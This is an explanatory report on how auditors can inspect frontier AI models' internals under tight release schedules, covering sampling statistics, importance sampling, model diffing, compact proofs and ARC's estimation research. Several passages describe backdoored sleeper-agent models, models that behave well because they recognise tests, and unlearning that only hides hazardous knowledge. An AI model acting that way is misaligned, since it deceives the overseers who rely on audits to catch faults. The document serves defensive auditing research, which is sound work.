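Anthropic released new models about once a month between June and November 2026. The dates below come from its system cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and from its announcement of the 5.2 models. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

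| Models | Date in 2026 | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 69 |

The table leaves out Opus 5.5, which also came out in this period. In the Fable and Mythos line alone, there were 84 days between the first two versions and 69 between the next two.

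One person working full time has about 380 hours in 69 days, enough to read about 190 attribution graphs at two hours each. Perhaps 50 of those would give satisfying insight if the success rate for Haiku still applied. Auditors actually have less than 69 days, because they can't test the finished model until training is nearly over.

Developers can save some time by preparing their tools on an early version of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a natural language autoencoder usually still works after the model it describes is trained further, although they did not study this carefully. An auditor could then have the tool ready when the final version arrives, but would still have to confirm its output.

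The time available for inspection has been shrinking as the stakes have risen. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low, but had raised the rating to low by the 5.1 models and kept it there for the 5.2 models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating, but complains that such judgements still come down to "vibes" once the developer has gathered its data. Evidence from a model's internals can inform these judgements, but developers also need to decide beforehand which results would stop a release.

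Anthropic has since relaxed its own deadline. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This could give auditors more time with each model. But the pause does not by itself stop the company from training new models or using them internally, where a misaligned model could also do harm.

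### What laws and agreements require

None of the main rules for frontier models specifically requires evidence from a model's internals. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission could use that access to inspect the model's internals, but the act does not require developers to do so. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments but lets them choose the methods.

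The newest commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for "internal controls" are due by January 31, 2027. Internal controls are normally company procedures, such as who must approve a release, so an auditor could check them without examining a model's activity.

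Access will largely determine what outside auditors can do. They can judge behaviour from transcripts. Anthropic was preparing to share transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, when it found the ones its first search had missed. To train a natural language autoencoder or trace a circuit, auditors would need the model's parameters or a developer willing to run the tools for them. If the developer ran the tools, auditors would also need a way to check that it had done so properly and had not left out unfavourable results.

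## What can a sample of circuits establish?

An auditor who can't trace every output can trace a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If no trace in the sample shows a fault, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on how common the fault is. That limit depends on the number of traces, not the model's size, so the sample needn't grow as models do, although each trace may take longer.

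### The rule of three

Suppose a fault occurs on a fraction p of prompts, and an auditor traces n prompts picked at random. If a trace always reveals the fault when it occurs, then

chance of n clean traces = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the auditor finds the value of p that would make this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so

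p ≈ 3/n

A clean sample of 300 therefore sets an upper limit of about 1% on the fault rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in 20 would be clean. The table shows how much work lower limits require at two hours per trace.

| Limit on the fault rate | Clean traces needed | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3 |
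| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | 3,000 |

One person could almost complete the first row in the roughly 3.5 months between large steps at the frontier. But a 1% limit is weak for a serious fault. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day could give 100,000 faulty answers a day within that limit. Even a limit of one in a million would allow ten a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually.

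AI agents could do the tracing. If a person then spent 12 minutes checking each trace, the last row would still take 300 person-years.

The arithmetic also assumes that traces never miss a fault. If a trace reveals the fault only half the time, auditors need twice as many traces to establish the same limit. They could estimate the miss rate by tracing models with planted faults, though planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

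A sample is still useful if it contains a fault. One fault in 300 traces raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 1% to about 1.6% and gives the auditor an example to investigate.

### When the sample is not random

If only a quarter of traces are readable, as with Haiku, an auditor needs 1,200 attempts and 2,400 hours to get 300 readable ones. The larger problem is that the readable prompts are no longer a random sample of all prompts:

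overall fault rate = ¼ · (rate among readable prompts) + ¾ · (rate among unreadable prompts)

The 300 clean traces limit the fault rate only among readable prompts. If 10% of the unreadable prompts involved a fault, the overall rate would be at least 7.5%, and no readable trace would show it. An auditor who knows nothing about the unreadable prompts can only say that the overall rate is below about 75%.

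The two groups probably differ, because unusual text, such as the scrambled request that Haiku refused, tends to be harder to trace and more useful to an attacker. Financial auditors generally count a sampled transaction as an error if they can't check it, and by that standard the audit would have 900 errors.

Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who don't respond, and one remedy is to try much harder to reach a random subset of them. An auditor could pick 60 of the 900 unreadable prompts at random and spend 20 hours on each, for another 1,200 hours. If all 60 were clean, the rate among unreadable prompts would be below about 5%, and the overall limit would be roughly 4%. This works only if the extra effort makes nearly all 60 readable, and error nodes can't be interpreted however long the auditor spends on them.

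The sample can also be unrepresentative because it consists of tests. A model may behave well on tests because it recognises them, and tracing more test prompts does not help if the mechanism it uses elsewhere never becomes active. Tracing has some advantage over reading the output, because it may show that this recognition influenced the answer. The auditor would then know not to generalise from the sample, but would still not know what the model does in ordinary use. Sampling real conversations avoids much of the problem, if the developer can share them without violating users' privacy.

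### What a trace adds to an ordinary test

The rule of three also applies to running the model and judging its answers. Generating 3 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $120,000 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens. Judging the answers would cost more, but another model could do most of it. Tracing the same prompts by hand would take 3,000 person-years. A random sample of traces is therefore a very inefficient way to measure how often a fault occurs when the fault is visible in the output.

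A trace can reveal a fault that the output does not, such as bad reasoning behind a correct answer. This will matter more if models write down less of their reasoning. Still, each trace is only one observation, and a probe or a natural language autoencoder may detect the same fault with far less work.

The stronger argument for tracing is that a mechanism found on one prompt may also govern others. If a single mechanism determines how a model treats a million different requests, an auditor who explains it could learn about all of them. This works only if the mechanism operates on the other requests and no other mechanism overrides it on any of them.

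Ordinary sampling also assumes that tested inputs are representative of untested ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose that a program's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. ARC argues that an estimate based only on structure should be adjusted for those 100 inputs alone, because nothing known about the structure connects them to the rest. An auditor who generalises from a trace needs to establish such a connection.

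Some evidence suggests that mechanisms carry over from one prompt to another. In the Dallas example, the California features that changed Haiku's answer came from a different prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also tried features for places that were not US states, and sometimes had to activate them more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

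Their work on poetry gave a similar result. The researchers could change the planned rhyme in one poem by adding a feature for the word "green" from another poem and suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit". This worked only at the line break before the second line, where the model had chosen the rhyme. The mechanism therefore transferred between poems, but an auditor who looked for it at the wrong token would have found nothing.

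Neurons also seem fairly consistent, since most of those that Tigges and colleagues studied had one dominant role. But exceptions can be rare enough for a small sample to miss. One neuron normally related to Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Similarly, the GPT-2 feature worked only for starting years ending between 06 and 14, so a trace of the prompt about 1711 would be a misleading guide to how the model handles a war that began in 1760. Reading the fixed connections would not be enough to find such exceptions either, because interference makes some connections look important even though they never affect an output.

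A second mechanism is harder to rule out. In the sleeper-agent experiment, traces of some prompts set in 2023 could correctly explain how the model writes secure code for every prompt set in 2023, but they would not show how it handles prompts set in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that mechanisms like those in their case studies operate more widely but say they cannot guarantee it.

After tracing a few prompts, an auditor can test whether the same mechanism operates on others. The auditor could suppress the relevant features on 3,000 new prompts of the same kind and have software check whether the answers change as predicted. If they always do, the rule of three puts the exception rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This takes compute but requires reading few additional graphs, so it is probably the best way to learn more from a trace than what happened on one prompt.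 It does not cover kinds of prompts that the auditor did not think to include.

### Choosing prompts that matter

An auditor can get tighter limits by concentrating on prompts where a fault would do the most harm. Suppose requests to change security-critical code make up one in 1,000 of the prompts a model receives. If the auditor traces 300 of these and finds no fault, the fault rate among them is below about 1%. Faulty answers to such requests then make up less than about one in 100,000 of all answers. A random sample of all prompts would need 300,000 clean traces, or 300 person-years of work, to reach the same limit. Concentrating on one category therefore reduces the work by a factor of 1,000, but the limit covers only faults in that category.

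Importance sampling extends this idea to prompts in general. The auditor picks suspicious prompts more often than they occur in ordinary use, then corrects for having done so:

estimated fault rate = average of [fault × (chance of the prompt in ordinary use ÷ chance of the auditor picking it)]

Here "fault" is 1 if the prompt shows a fault and 0 if it doesn't. A faulty prompt that the auditor was 100 times more likely to pick counts as a hundredth of a fault.

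*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested this on very small language models, including one with two layers, by estimating how often a model would produce a particular rare token on a given kind of text. Importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that led to the token. Other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, a simple form of forecasting. They fitted a probability distribution to that activity and calculated how much of the distribution lay in the region that would produce the token.

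In two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of text, the best importance-sampling method had errors of 2.2 and 3.2. The best extrapolation method had errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess had errors of 6.5 and 6.9. So a directed search helped most, at least in models this small.

The 2026 paper on rare events describes weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, the search often finds no triggering input, and the estimate drops to zero. This is dangerous in an audit because the zero could be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe. The search also requires exact probabilities for input sequences, which an auditor could not easily get for real users' prompts. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, partly because language models' internal activity contains extreme values that the fitted distribution does not capture well.

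*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule for very small probabilities, where underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time on false alarms. The paper also describes breaking a rare event into stages. If one input in 100 reaches a first warning level, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those produces the fault, the overall rate is one in a million. An auditor can estimate each stage with thousands of samples instead of millions, but needs a measure that rises as the model gets closer to the fault. Such a measure is much easier to define for a particular token than for a fault that nobody suspects.

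### Inspecting only what changed

When a developer updates a model, an auditor can look for differences from the previous version instead of starting again. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tools that programmers use to review the 50 lines that changed in a program without rereading a million that didn't. The comparison makes AI auditing look somewhat easier than it is, because fine-tuning can make small changes to nearly every part of a network, and the auditor still has to work out which ones matter.

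A method published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 tries to separate changes in the model from changes in the text used to study it. Researchers start with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary data. They then train it further in stages that cover the combinations of two models and two datasets. If a feature changes when they switch models but not when they switch only the data, the change probably reflects something the new model learned. They applied the method to sleeper agents.

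In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published a more direct comparison as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. An auditor can compare when each MLP neuron activates, and what it adds to the running total, before and after fine-tuning. The auditor doesn't need a dictionary, and each neuron already has a counterpart in the base model.

Shone and Dunlap tested this on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, of three kinds:

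- a backdoor, which a trigger in the prompt activates
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs although those outputs seem unrelated to it

The researchers looked for the neurons behind each behaviour and used the differences to build auditing methods that find such behaviour from the weights. These methods helped an auditor discover what the fine-tuning had added. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. If this holds more widely, many of an auditor's labels would still be correct after an update. But a harmful update could consist largely of familiar neurons activating in new situations, which a list of labels would not reveal.

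The researchers also examined public models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting generalised beyond the training text, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. An ordinary test would show that the model now answered fewer questions correctly, so a developer might conclude the training had worked. Internal comparison found something that test scores can't show, and it did not require a complete account of the model.

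*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to choose which outputs to examine. Its method, WeightWatch, finds the main directions in which the weights changed and monitors activity along them. Across 13 models with backdoors, it flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered outputs the first time it encountered them, and fewer than 1.2% of harmless ones. Even at 44%, if triggers are rare, a flagged output is about 37 times more likely to contain the trigger than one picked at random. That would greatly reduce the number of traces an auditor needs.

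If one output in 100,000 contained a trigger, most flags would still be false alarms, and WeightWatch could raise up to 1,200 of them for each output that did contain one. Steering the models along the same directions completely stopped the backdoor in nine of the 13. WeightWatch also detected 36% to 95% of the cases in which three other models encountered material they had supposedly forgotten.

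Models with planted behaviours may be unusually easy to audit in this way. In experiments on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, narrow fine-tuning left traces strong enough to appear in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces. Developers' real updates usually use much more varied data than a planted backdoor does, so their effects may be harder to find.

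Comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as a hidden trigger that was already in the base model. A model trained from scratch has no base model to compare with, though Anthropic's Fellows have extended the approach to models with different architectures. An auditor who relies on comparison therefore needs a thorough audit of an earlier version, or must accept the risk that its faults have persisted.

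### Proving performance from an explanation

Sampling leaves most inputs untested, but a formal proof can cover all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether understanding a model makes such a proof shorter. The researchers used transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, trained to output the largest of several numbers.

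The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. For a model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a program could instead check whether the larger number in every pair receives more attention, which takes only 2,016 comparisons. The program would then have to allow for everything this explanation leaves out.

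*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure. Researchers write a verifier, a program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation lets the verifier guarantee a high minimum with little compute, while a poor one gives a minimum too low to be useful or requires almost as much work as trying every input. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation without asking a human expert whether it sounds right, and agents that read circuits need this kind of grading.

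The 2024 experiments gave preliminary support for this. More understanding led to more compact proofs, and the closer the guaranteed minimum came to the model's real accuracy, the more faithful the explanation tended to be. But the researchers could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Every part of an explanation leaves out small effects with no apparent pattern. Many of these cancel out in reality, but a worst-case proof has to assume that they all push the model towards a wrong answer. If these errors used up a fifth of the remaining safety margin at each layer, a model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, would have about a millionth of its original margin left.

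*Evaluating Explanations* cites later projects from 2024 and 2025 that use the method. Applying it to a frontier model would require both better proofs and a precise definition of the behavior being proved. "Output the largest number" is easy to define mathematically, but nobody has an equally precise definition of an honest answer. The 2024 paper suggests replacing the worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC is attempting.

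### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without waiting for it to do so. A detector would label each output as catastrophic or not, and an algorithm would then use the structure of the model and the detector to calculate how often the catastrophic label would occur. ARC explains that this might work even if no sample had ever contained a catastrophic output.

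*Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if three conditions are all true, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but an auditor who understood the structure would need only about 3 million. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

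ARC's central conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is roughly that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling with the same compute. ARC expects the algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

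ARC expects these explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible, so only the algorithm would read them. This would remove the human labour that limits circuit tracing. ARC hopes software could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

However, an outside auditor might not be able to check a developer's explanation. ARC does not think its version of the principle needs such a check, because the software that builds the explanation can observe all of training. A version with checking would multiply the compute needed by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

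So far, the approach works only on simple networks. The earlier experiments with rare tokens used small trained language models. The team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that research. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main result. Its algorithm starts with the average, spread and correlations of the inputs, then estimates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any individual input.

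ARC tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In some cases, the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer in practice because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. It did particularly well at estimating the probability of rare events. A million samples are almost useless for measuring a probability far below one in a million. With similar compute, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%.

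These networks have about 330,000 parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has 2 million times as many. They also have random weights, so they have learned nothing and have no hidden motives or triggers to find. The algorithm depends on this randomness, which keeps the activity in each layer close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. Training creates more complicated patterns, and the algorithm would need some way to choose which ones to track.

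ARC has made partial progress on trained two-layer networks, but only when the hidden layer is extremely wide and training changes just the second layer. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's new executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to focus on it for six months. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for research competitions, to find better algorithms for random networks. The contest's announcement calls trained networks "remarkably hard" and notes that ARC's existing methods break down as networks get deeper.
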